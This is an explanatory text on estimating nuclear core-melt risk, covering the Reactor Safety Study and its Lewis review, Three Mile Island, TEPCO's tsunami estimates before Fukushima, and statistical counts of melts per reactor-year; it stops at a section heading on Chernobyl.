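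| After the pipe breaks | Result | Pumps fail independently | A tenth of pump failures disable both pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling work | No melt | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | Melt, small release | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| Cooling and containment fail | Melt, large release | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Power fails | Melt, large release | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All melts | | 2.0 | 11.8 |

The last column allows for common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several parts at once. A mechanic might service both pumps wrongly, or both might be in a room that floods. Each pump is as reliable as before, but melts become almost six times as frequent. A third identical pump would hardly help if the same fault disabled it too. The result therefore depends heavily on the share of failures that have a common cause, which is much harder to measure than the failure rate of one pump.

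A full assessment adds up thousands of such sequences and estimates how much radioactivity each would release and how many people the release would harm. Rasmussen's team ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. Analysts now divide the work into three levels: core damage, release from the building, and harm to the public (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*). Studies of the third level are relatively rare.

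Event trees allow only success or failure at each point, although a real valve may fail partially and leak. Rasmussen's team treated doubtful cases as complete failures and assumed that a core either melts entirely or not at all.

### One melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the frequency of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty factor of 5 either way (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). For the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, the central estimate implied an average of one melt every 200 years. The study predicted that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. The most likely outcome was less than one death and less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

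The chances of a worse accident fell quickly with its size:

| Early deaths | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest value reported) | about 1 in 1 billion |

No accident record could have supplied an exceedance curve like this one in 1975. The curve steepens as the death toll rises. The chance of exceeding a given toll falls by a factor of about three between 10 and 100 deaths, but by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 3,300. The calculation therefore gave the tail an upper limit, which depended on the worst combination of release, weather and population that the team had modelled.

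The Reactor Safety Study estimated that, for 100 reactors, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million per year. Its executive summary gave the same chance for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city. Hurricanes that deadly occurred about once in 25 years and earthquakes about once in 50. The gap was so large that the team could argue that even a tenfold error would not change the ranking.

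The comparison with meteorites counted only deaths within about a year of the accident. Elsewhere, the summary gives a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year of an accident that would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. At the same probability, the curve for early deaths shows fewer than ten. The comparison therefore left out most of the expected victims of large reactor accidents. The meteorite figure was also calculated, since no such impact had happened either.

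### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the report, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its members included both defenders and critics of the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and the study a large advance on earlier ones. The group could not tell whether the study's probability of core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but declined to say by how much.

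In the reviewers' clearest example, Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three fail together one time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team had no way to decide between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as much.

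They preferred an estimate from operating experience, although it rested on a single event. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had once shown that the emergency shutdown system was inoperable, which amounted to one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation. If monthly tests leave such a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 when needed, four to five times the study's figure.

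The reviewers also objected that the team had studied only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100 plants without widening the uncertainty. Peach Bottom had an automatic pump shutoff that cut its calculated melt probability for one type of accident by a factor of ten, but many other reactors lacked this feature.

Some of the study's errors overstated the risk. The team gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency and often used the cautious assumptions customary in regulation. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a reply from the consulting firm Science Applications that drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, but even it concludes that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. In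 The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis told an interviewer it was "exactly right" that the findings might be correct but impossible to check.

The NRC accepted the criticism on 18 January 1979. In a statement to Congress from its chairman, Hendrie (1979), the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still wanted its staff to make more use of the method, mainly to compare accident sequences or designs. This was reasonable, since an error that affects both sides of a comparison may largely cancel. The method had already proved useful. Rasmussen's team had found that the largest contributor to melt risk in pressurized-water reactors was a fault involving a check valve, and the affected plants had dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review.

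### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down. It had been running at nearly full power when, at 4:00 a.m., the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, led the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979), he calls the pump failure "extremely small and unimportant".

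The turbine shut down and the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened, as it should, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Backup pumps for the steam generators started, but someone had left two valves shut, and no water reached them for the first eight minutes.

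Emergency cooling of the core started automatically after about two minutes. But the operators relied on a gauge to judge how full the system was, and as the pressure fell, the gauge rose instead of falling. Their training had warned them against overfilling, so they cut the emergency flow back sharply. The water boiled down below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core melted. Some of the molten fuel reached the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which held. The containment building also held. The accident rates 5 on INES, but Sornette and colleagues describe the release of radioactive gases and iodine as small.

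The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. In 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had stuck open in much the same way as the one at Three Mile Island. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

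### What the record could show before and after

*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* puts American experience before the accident at about 400 reactor-years. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 500 without citing a source. The lower figure is probably closer.

With no core melts in 500 reactor-years, the upper limit on the rate is 6 per 1,000 reactor-years; with none in 400, it is 7.5 per 1,000. The study's estimate of 0.05 per 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, was at least 120 times lower, so the record was far too short to confirm or refute it. If the estimate was right, the chance of 400 reactor-years without a core melt was 98%, but at ten times that rate it was still 82%.

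The accident was much stronger evidence about the rate of core melts than the accident-free years before it. At the study's central rate, the chance of a melt within the first 400 reactor-years was 2%. At ten times that rate, it was 18%. Someone who had considered the central rate ten times as plausible as the higher one should therefore have considered them about equally plausible after the accident. At 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the top of the study's own range, the chance was about 10%, so a melt would not have been especially surprising. If the study's central rate was 12 times too high, as the industry-side reply suggests for the study's results in general, the chance was only 1 in 600. The central estimate was therefore probably too low, at least as an average for American reactors of the 1970s, but one accident was not enough to show by how much.

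The Three Mile Island accident was also an indirect test of the Reactor Safety Study's calculation. The reactor was a pressurized-water reactor like Surry's, but it came from a different manufacturer, and its steam generators held much less water, which left operators less time to respond. The accident may therefore be stronger evidence against applying the study's results for two plants to all the others than against the results for those two plants.

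The accident also gave defenders of the study a good argument. Rasmussen's team had concluded that transients, small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to reflect this finding. Three Mile Island began as a transient, turned into a small leak when a valve stuck open, and became a core melt through human error. According to the American Nuclear Society, the accident restored the study's credibility.

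But naming the right kinds of failure is a weaker success than predicting how often they combine. The operators at Three Mile Island deliberately cut back a working safety system because they misunderstood the state of the plant. Human reliability analysis, as Sornette and colleagues describe it, covers only unintentional failures, and it is hard to list in advance every mistaken belief a trained person might act on.

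The study was too pessimistic about what would follow a melt. Rasmussen's team expected the molten core to get through the containment eventually, usually through the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island, the fuel partially melted but never left the steel vessel. The study's event trees had no branch for such a partial melt. This helps explain why *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* could find the accident consistent with the study. It compared the probability of such a small release rather than the probability of a melt.

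### Why nobody can prove the list complete

A calculated melt frequency adds up the frequencies of the scenarios that the analysts thought of, so leaving one out always makes the total too low. Better data on valves and pumps can improve the estimates for the included scenarios, but can't reveal a missing one.

Rasmussen's team admitted that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every sequence that mattered. It argued that an important omission was unlikely, because the team knew where all the significant radioactivity in a plant was, and a large release could happen only if fuel melted. This limits the possible end states, but many different sequences may lead to them. The team also knew that its coverage of sabotage was incomplete, because it had found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it.

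Lewis and colleagues agreed that mathematical completeness is impossible, but argued that the missing scenarios matter only if together they could at least double the risk. Some of them thought experience gave grounds for confidence. The study's estimated melt frequency was less than a hundred times below the limit set by the accident-free record. If common routes to a melt were missing from the list, their early stages should have begun to appear in operating plants, and apart from one possible case none had. But Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the total melt frequency, including unknown sequences, was well below the limit set by experience.

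Von Hippel's doubt seems right for frequencies this low. Suppose the team had overlooked a scenario that leads to a melt once in 2,000 reactor-years. The true rate would be eleven times the calculated one, yet there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such melt in 200 reactor-years. Partial versions of the scenario would be more common, so the more confident reviewers had a sound argument in that respect. But partial versions are useful as warnings only if someone recognizes them, and before Three Mile Island few people had seen the Davis-Besse incident as a partial version of a melt.

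The possible exception was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, seven months after the study's draft came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) describes how workers checking for air leaks with candles set fire to the foam they were using to seal them. The fire spread along the electrical cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, and the operators had to improvise to keep the core covered. Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final report and concluded that fires contributed negligibly to the overall risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced.

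In a later assessment of five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists failures that experience had taught analysts to recognize better since 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. It also lists new ways to recover from an accident, so revisions can lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objects to what risk assessments assume, for example that plants always comply with safety rules and have no design faults. It points out that there are hundreds of reports of design problems each year.

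A risk assessment can therefore give a best estimate of the melt frequency, but it can't give an upper limit unless one assumes that the missing scenarios are unimportant. In its later assessment, the NRC advises caution with any calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the target many countries now set for new plants.

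## The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its six reactors melted down. A risk assessment needs the frequency of such floods, which has to be estimated from records of past high water, as it was for the Dutch dikes. But only a handful of large tsunamis are known to have hit the coast near Fukushima in more than a thousand years, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to estimate the largest plausible wave from them.

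### Estimates from 3.1 m to 15.7 m

The coast at the site originally rose to 30–35 m above the sea. TEPCO dug the ground down to 10 m for reactors 1 to 4 and to 13 m for reactors 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the main reason was the cost of installing and running pumps that would lift cooling water to a higher site. (All heights here are above the local port's reference level, about 0.7 m below mean sea level.)

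For the first reactor's licence in 1966, TEPCO assumed a tsunami of 3.1 m. A tide gauge at Onahama, 50 km to the south, had recorded this level in May 1960, when waves from a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile reached Japan. Engineers elsewhere also worked from historical records at the time, but they usually added a margin to the largest recorded event and assumed that it would happen at the closest possible point to the plant. TEPCO did neither. It later made several new estimates:

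| Year | Height | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide gauge reading of the 1960 Chile tsunami |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Simulated local earthquakes, the worst of magnitude 8 |
| 2007 | about 5 m | Disaster plans of two prefectures |
| 2008 | up to 15.7 m | Trial calculation with the 1896 earthquake moved south |
| 2008 | up to 9.2 m | Trial calculation with the Jōgan earthquake of 869 |
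| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data |
| 2011 | 13.1 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m | The actual tsunami |

The 2002 estimate used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which included a fixed list of earthquake sources based on historical tsunamis. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, varying details such as the position and angle of each fault. The highest simulated wave came from a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude TEPCO raised from 7.9 to 8. The list had no source in the stretch of the deep Japan Trench opposite the plant, because no large earthquake had been recorded there. The simulations therefore covered uncertainty about the listed earthquakes but not the possibility that the list was incomplete. The Lewis group had worried about the same gap in the Reactor Safety Study.

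A government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had proposed that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. To estimate the tsunami this could cause at the site, TEPCO calculated what would happen if the 1896 earthquake, which had caused a 38 m tsunami more than 100 km to the north, struck off Fukushima instead. In the calculation, the water reached 8.4 m to 10.2 m at the shore in front of the reactors and 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, more than five metres above the ground around reactors 1 to 4.

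The match between the calculated 15.7 m and the actual 15.5 m in 2011 is partly luck. At the shore, the calculation was about three metres too low. The real earthquake was also much larger than the one in the calculation, and waves from different parts of the fault happened to reach the plant almost together, reinforcing each other. But a warning did not have to be this accurate to be useful, since any wave well above 10 m would have flooded the buildings.

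### The Jōgan tsunami of 869

On 13 July 869, the Jōgan earthquake sent a tsunami across the coast around Sendai, north of the plant. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis listed the event, citing 19 studies published between 1868 and 1969. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, therefore reject the common claim that nobody had documented it until 2001. The catalogue put the earthquake at magnitude 8.6 and gave the tsunami an intensity of 4, among its highest values for Japan. That intensity corresponds to an average height of about 11 m, but averages for old events often rest on a few reports by chroniclers who may never have visited the coast.

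The sand that the waves left inland provided better evidence. In 2001, researchers who had studied these deposits suggested that about three such tsunamis had occurred in 3,000 years. However, they placed the source further north and estimated the wave at only 2 m to 4 m on the Fukushima coast. By 2008, other researchers had extended the possible source southwards, based on a new survey of deposits. TEPCO ran their model and calculated a wave of 8.7 m to 9.2 m at the plant.

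TEPCO then drilled five boreholes along the coast and found tsunami deposits in the two north of the plant but not in the three to the south. It considered the results partly inconsistent with the model and a reason for more research. The lack of deposits in the south was weak evidence against a large wave, since a tsunami doesn't leave sand everywhere, and later erosion or construction can remove it.

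The Jōgan evidence did not by itself predict what happened in 2011. The calculated wave of 9.2 m would have flooded the pumps at 4 m but stayed 0.8 m below the main buildings. That margin was small for a calculation whose result had risen by at least 4.7 m since the 2001 model. The evidence also showed that the accepted estimate of 5.7 m was probably too low, and that great earthquakes could occur much closer to the plant than Chile.

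### Three reactors without power or cooling

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while 4, 5 and 6 were already off. The shaking cut all six power lines to the plant, but the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Klügel (2014), in *Lessons not yet learned from the Fukushima disaster*, describes the reactors at this point as safely on their way to a cold shutdown. The first tsunami alert, issued three minutes after the earthquake, was for a 3 m wave.

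The earthquake lowered the site by about 0.66 m. A gauge 1.5 km offshore recorded the first wave at about 15:27 and the second at about 15:35, although its clock may have been wrong, according to TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site*. Water knocked out the seawater pumps, which removed the reactors' decay heat and cooled most of the diesel generators. It then flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators. Synolakis and Kânoğlu count 12 of the plant's 13 generators as damaged.

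This was a common-cause failure, since the generators shared a low-lying site and most of them needed seawater for cooling. The flood also disabled the batteries at reactors 1 and 2, so the operators lost their instruments and could not tell which safety systems were working. Outside help was slow to arrive because the earthquake and tsunami had also wrecked the region's roads and towns.

Fuel damage at reactor 1 began within four to five hours of the earthquake. The fuel in reactor 3 melted next, followed by the fuel in reactor 2 on the evening of 14 March.

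### Why a short catalogue hides the largest earthquakes

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how earthquakes of different sizes are distributed. Each step of one magnitude makes them roughly ten times rarer. It also means about 32 times as much seismic moment, which measures an earthquake's size as the area of fault that slips, multiplied by the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. The chance that an earthquake's moment exceeds M therefore falls as a power of M:

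P(moment > M) ∝ M^(−β), where β is about 0.6 to 0.7

This is a power-law tail with tail index β. Because β is below 1, the mean moment would be infinite if the law held for arbitrarily large earthquakes. It can't, because the plates of the earth's crust move only so far each year, which limits the moment that earthquakes can release. The distribution must therefore end at some maximum magnitude or fall off steeply around it.

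According to *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011), the official Japanese hazard map put the maximum earthquake magnitude at about 7.7 for the area that broke in 2011. Kagan and Jackson attribute such low figures largely to the habit of guessing the maximum from past earthquakes. Many seismologists also divided the fault into segments and assumed that each could produce only an earthquake of its own characteristic size.

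Treating the largest earthquake on record as the largest possible one can underestimate the maximum but never overestimate it. Suppose that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen off this coast once every 350 years on average, and that earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The largest earthquake in a 35-year record would then typically be about magnitude 8. A 50-year record would have an 87% chance of containing no magnitude 9 earthquake. Even the 400 years of earthquake history, starting in 1611, behind the plant's seismic design would have had a 32% chance of containing none.

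Kagan and Jackson first tried to estimate the maximum magnitude statistically, using earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 along the whole trench from Japan to Kamchatka. They determined β fairly well, at about 0.61. For the maximum, they found a lower limit of about 8.2, which was enough to show that the official figure was too low. They found no upper limit, because the data were compatible with a power law that never ended.

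Kagan and Jackson find that the estimated maximum magnitude does not differ significantly between the world's subduction zones, the places where one plate slides beneath another. This suggests that what is possible off Kamchatka is also possible off Fukushima, even though the trench is some 3,000 km long. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), a companion paper, concludes that magnitudes above 9 should be possible in all the major subduction zones. The estimates are imprecise, so they could have missed a real difference between zones. Even so, assuming a similar maximum everywhere was a better default than assuming that each stretch of coast had already had its largest possible earthquake.

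Their second method uses the movement of the plates. Over a long enough time, earthquakes have to release most of the movement that builds up along the fault. The frequency of moderate earthquakes is well known, and one can use it to calculate the total movement released for any assumed maximum magnitude. With β at 2/3, raising the maximum from 7.7 to 9.0 makes the total about 4.5 times larger, because the rare, very large earthquakes account for so much of the movement. The total matches the movement of the plates when the maximum is 9.0 to 9.7.

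This is more informative than the catalogue alone, but it depends on poorly known quantities, such as the width of the fault and the share of the movement that earthquakes release. Doubling or halving either one changes the maximum magnitude by about 0.6. Kagan's 1997 estimate was 8.5 to 8.7, and his 2004 estimate with Peter Bird was 9.6. Before the accident, the method did not point clearly to magnitude 9, but every version of it gave a maximum well above 7.7.

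Kagan and Jackson estimate that earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more hit this coast every 300 to 400 years. If none happened in the 1,142 years between 869 and 2011, the rule of three gives a return period of at least about 380 years. The lower part of their range therefore fits the history badly, unless an earthquake in 1611 was also about this large, as some researchers think. Other estimates run up to 1,000 years, but even that would be ten times as frequent as the 1-in-10,000-year event that nuclear engineers usually plan for. The size of the 2011 earthquake should not have been a surprise, even though nobody could have predicted its date.

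### Klügel's theory of records

Jens-Uwe Klügel, who works at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, thinks the accident discredited the usual practice of choosing a design level by its probability of exceedance. Klügel (2016), in *Risk and Hazard Assessment of Extreme Natural Events for Critical Infrastructures*, proposes using the mathematics of records as a supplement. A record is a value larger than all those before it. If the values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, each of the first n is equally likely to be the largest, so the nth is a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is then

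1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 4 for 31 observations and about 5 for 83. This holds for any continuous distribution, so it needs no assumption about the tail. It is a useful check on whether the data are stable over time, but for the same reason it gives no information about how high the next record will be.

It can also mislead about when the next record will come. Klügel calculates that after 83 years of data, the expected number of records takes another 143 years to rise by one, well beyond the 60-year life of a new plant. But the 83 years of data and 60 years of operation also happen to total 143 years, and the largest value in that period is equally likely to fall in any year. The chance of a new record during the plant's life is therefore 60/143, or 42%.

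Klügel proposes assuming that the next record will be twice the present one. If the plant might still be running when that record comes, the designer should use the record after that, four times the present one. Where possible, the factors apply to energy. The strongest wind in 28 years at Gösgen was 31.6 m/s, and since energy rises with the square of the speed, the next two records would be 44.7 m/s and 63.2 m/s. A conventional extreme value analysis gave 43.2 m/s for the 10,000-year wind. Klügel also claims that the method would have predicted an earthquake of up to magnitude 9.5 near Fukushima and a tsunami of more than 30 m, but does not show the calculation.

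No general law supports the factor of two. Suppose the losses, or wave heights, follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, and that the second largest value is s. The largest is then simply a value known to exceed s, and the chance that it is more than r times as large is

P(X > rs, given X > s) = (rs)^(−α) / s^(−α) = r^(−α)

With r = 2, this probability is 71% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 1 and 12.5% for α = 3, so the median ratio is 2 only when α is 1. With a thin tail, the chance of doubling falls towards zero as the record grows, and in 1953 the sea at Hook of Holland rose only 17% above its previous record. The Fisher–Tippett theorem allows exponential tails and tails with a finite maximum as well as heavy tails, although Klügel argues that heavy tails follow from it.

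Klügel also gives the probability that the next record will be at least double the last as 2/n, or 2% after 100 observations. But 2/n is the chance that the latest of n observations is among the two largest. Under a Pareto tail, the probability that the next record will be at least double the last is 2^(−α), regardless of the number of observations.

The starting point matters just as much. Doubling an earthquake's moment adds 0.2 to its magnitude, so two doublings raise the hazard map's 7.7 to 8.1 and the catalogue's 8.6 for Jōgan to 9.0. Doubling the 3.1 m reading at Onahama twice gives 12.5 m, less than the 2011 wave. The 38 m wave of 1896 exceeds the 2011 wave without any doubling. An engineer using the method would still have had to decide whether to count old or distant events, which was what the Japanese experts disagreed about.

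### Statistical error and the decision to wait

The estimates of 3.1 m and 5.7 m were largely statistical failures, because they treated a short history as if it contained the worst case. That explanation is less convincing after 2008, because TEPCO then had a calculation that put water five metres deep around its reactors without assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake.

The IAEA lists TEPCO's reasons for not acting on the trial calculations. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method was the accepted standard, and the government's Central Disaster Management Council did not include the source either. Scientists in Japan did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible in the trench, and the Jōgan earthquake needed more study. The standard and the council had both left out the source because no large earthquake was on record there, so TEPCO's first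 three reasons rested largely on the same lack of evidence.

A probabilistic study that TEPCO presented in 2006 seemed more reassuring. It put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 m at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, though TEPCO regarded this as a trial of the method, not the actual frequency. Klügel objected in an earlier paper that the company relied on the mean of the experts' weighted opinions and ignored the higher results. If one opinion was that such waves come every 350 years, however, it can have had a weight of at most 0.35% in a mean of 1 in 100,000. Giving so little weight to a possibility that the experts could not rule out was a larger mistake than relying on the mean.

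TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the earthquake sources in 2009 and set up a working group on tsunami protection in August 2010. It took no interim measures against the higher waves, although it had raised the pumps to deal with the lower estimates. The regulator did not press TEPCO. By the end of 2010, the regulator had received the company's earthquake reviews for three of the reactors. These did not include a tsunami assessment, which was due by 2016.

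People have judged this delay very differently. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. In 2019, a court acquitted three former TEPCO executives. According to the earthquake news site Temblor, the judge found that they had prepared adequately given what was known. However, engineers can act on much less certainty than a criminal court needs to find that individuals broke the law. Klügel thinks that one diesel generator away from the shore, and a raised pool or a well for emergency cooling, would most likely have prevented the worst of the accident. Such precautions were worth taking even if the 15.7 m wave was only a serious possibility.

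The Onagawa plant, about 120 km to the north, shows that a safety margin can protect a plant even when the forecast is poor. In 1970 its owner, Tohoku Electric, estimated a tsunami of only 2 m to 3 m, which was no better than TEPCO's figure, but it built the plant at a height of 14.8 m. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 m there, and the plant suffered little damage.

After the accident, Japan began requiring safety upgrades to existing plants when new knowledge warrants them. Under IAEA guidance, hazard assessments should use prehistoric evidence as well as historical records, and compare similar faults elsewhere when local evidence is missing. By that standard, the earthquakes of 1960 in Chile and 1964 in Alaska, of magnitudes 9.5 and 9.2, would have justified assuming a magnitude of 9 or more off Japan while TEPCO was still building the plant. In 2015, Western European regulators went further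 and asked for every relevant natural hazard to be assessed deterministically, starting from an assumed severe event, and also probabilistically "as far as practicable".

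## Counting core melts per reactor-year

The calculations made before Fukushima went wrong because they left out a great earthquake off the coast from the plant. Counting past accidents avoids this problem, because every melted reactor is included whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. However, very few reactors have melted.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) make the simplest estimate in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They count five core damage accidents at commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. Over about 15,000 reactor-years, that is a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. The estimate is more than three times the limit that many countries set for existing plants.

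### From a count to an interval

The rule of three covers only records without any events. Suppose again that each of n reactor-years has the same small chance p of a melt, independently of the others, so that the expected number of melts is λ = np. There are about nᵏ/k! ways to choose the k reactor-years in which melts occur. Each choice has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the second factor is close to e^(−λ). The chance of exactly k melts is therefore

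P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. With k = 0, it gives e^(−λ), and setting that to 5% gives λ = 3, as before.

We look for the lowest and highest λ reasonably compatible with five melts. The chance of five or more melts is 2.5% if λ is 1.62, and the chance of five or fewer is 2.5% if λ is 11.67. Dividing both values of λ by 15,000 reactor-years gives an interval of 1.1 to 7.8 per 10,000 reactor-years, which Wheatley and colleagues round to 1 and 10.

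No commercial reactor has melted since 2011, so the same count is now divided by the IAEA's total of 20,551 reactor-years. The rate falls to 2.4 melts per 10,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,100, with an interval of 0.8 to 5.7 per 10,000. At that rate, the 415 reactors now running would have a core melt about once every ten years on average, with an interval of once every four years to once every thirty.

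This interval is too narrow, because it treats the three melts at Fukushima as independent. Raju counts them separately, since each reactor also contributes its own operating time to the total. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count them as one, since a single tsunami caused all three. Five is the right count for estimating how often a reactor melts, and three for how often an accident happens. But only the three accidents are independent. They give a rate of 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with an interval of 0.3 to 4.3. If we assume that an accident melts 5/3 reactors on average, the interval for the melt rate per reactor widens to between 0.5 and 7.1 per 10,000, and this still ignores the uncertainty about the 5/3.

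Most of the published estimates also appeared within a few years of Fukushima, partly because of it. A record that ends with an accident gives too high a rate on average, which is the problem Hemelrijk noticed in the Dutch flood data. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, found four level 7 meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or 1 in 3,625, and rounded this to 1 in 5,000 to allow for the bias. At the rounded rate, 440 reactors would have one meltdown about every eleven years. The paper gives the interval as "once every few decades", which is longer than its own figures imply, and SciTechDaily's *Likelihood of Nuclear Accident 200 Times Greater than Previously Thought* (2012) reports 10 to 20 years.

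If accidents are independent and their rate is constant, subtracting one from the count exactly corrects for a record that ends with an accident. By Raju's figures, the world's reactors had run for about 14,600 reactor-years when the tsunami struck. Reducing the count for that period from three accidents to two lowers the rate from 2.1 to 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years, close to the 1.5 from the longer record.

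### Which accidents to count

The IAEA publishes no historical list of core melts. Its members must report events of level 2 and above, but according to Rose and Sweeting, the public can see these reports for only twelve months. Each group of researchers has therefore compiled its own list from other sources, and the lists differ a good deal.

Raju counts eight melts in 15,247 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,906. Besides the usual five, he includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. At Saint-Laurent, about 50 kg of fuel melted in 1969, and the fuel in one channel melted in 1980. Wheatley and colleagues mention a common threshold of 1% of the core, which would exclude very small melts. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Their four accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl,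 Fukushima and a 1967 melt at Chapelcross in Scotland, which is not on Raju's list.

*The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) gives the highest rate, eleven melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. Its count includes Chapelcross and two American prototypes cooled by liquid sodium. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts ten melts, with Fukushima as one and a noncommercial experimental reactor in Idaho included. Counting such an accident adds a melt without adding the reactor's operating time to the reactor-years.

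The table applies the different choices to the same 20,551 reactor-years:

| What counts | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, and Fukushima as one | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| The same, with Chernobyl | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.3 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 5 | 2.4 | 0.8 to 5.7 |
| The same, with Saint-Laurent and Greifswald | 8 | 3.9 | 1.7 to 7.7 |
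| The same, with Chapelcross and two prototypes | 11 | 5.4 | 2.7 to 9.6 |

The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, so the choice of accidents matters about as much as chance does. A check of a commercial plant's risk assessment should leave out prototypes and any melt too small to meet the assessment's definition of core damage. That leaves three accidents, or five if each reactor is counted separately.

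The threshold matters even more when lesser accidents are counted. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, estimate a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world in five randomly chosen years, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above. These are averages over history, including years when few reactors existed. For today's fleet, two level 7 accidents in 20,551 reactor-years imply about an 18% chance of at least one more in five years.

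### Whether Chernobyl belongs in the sample

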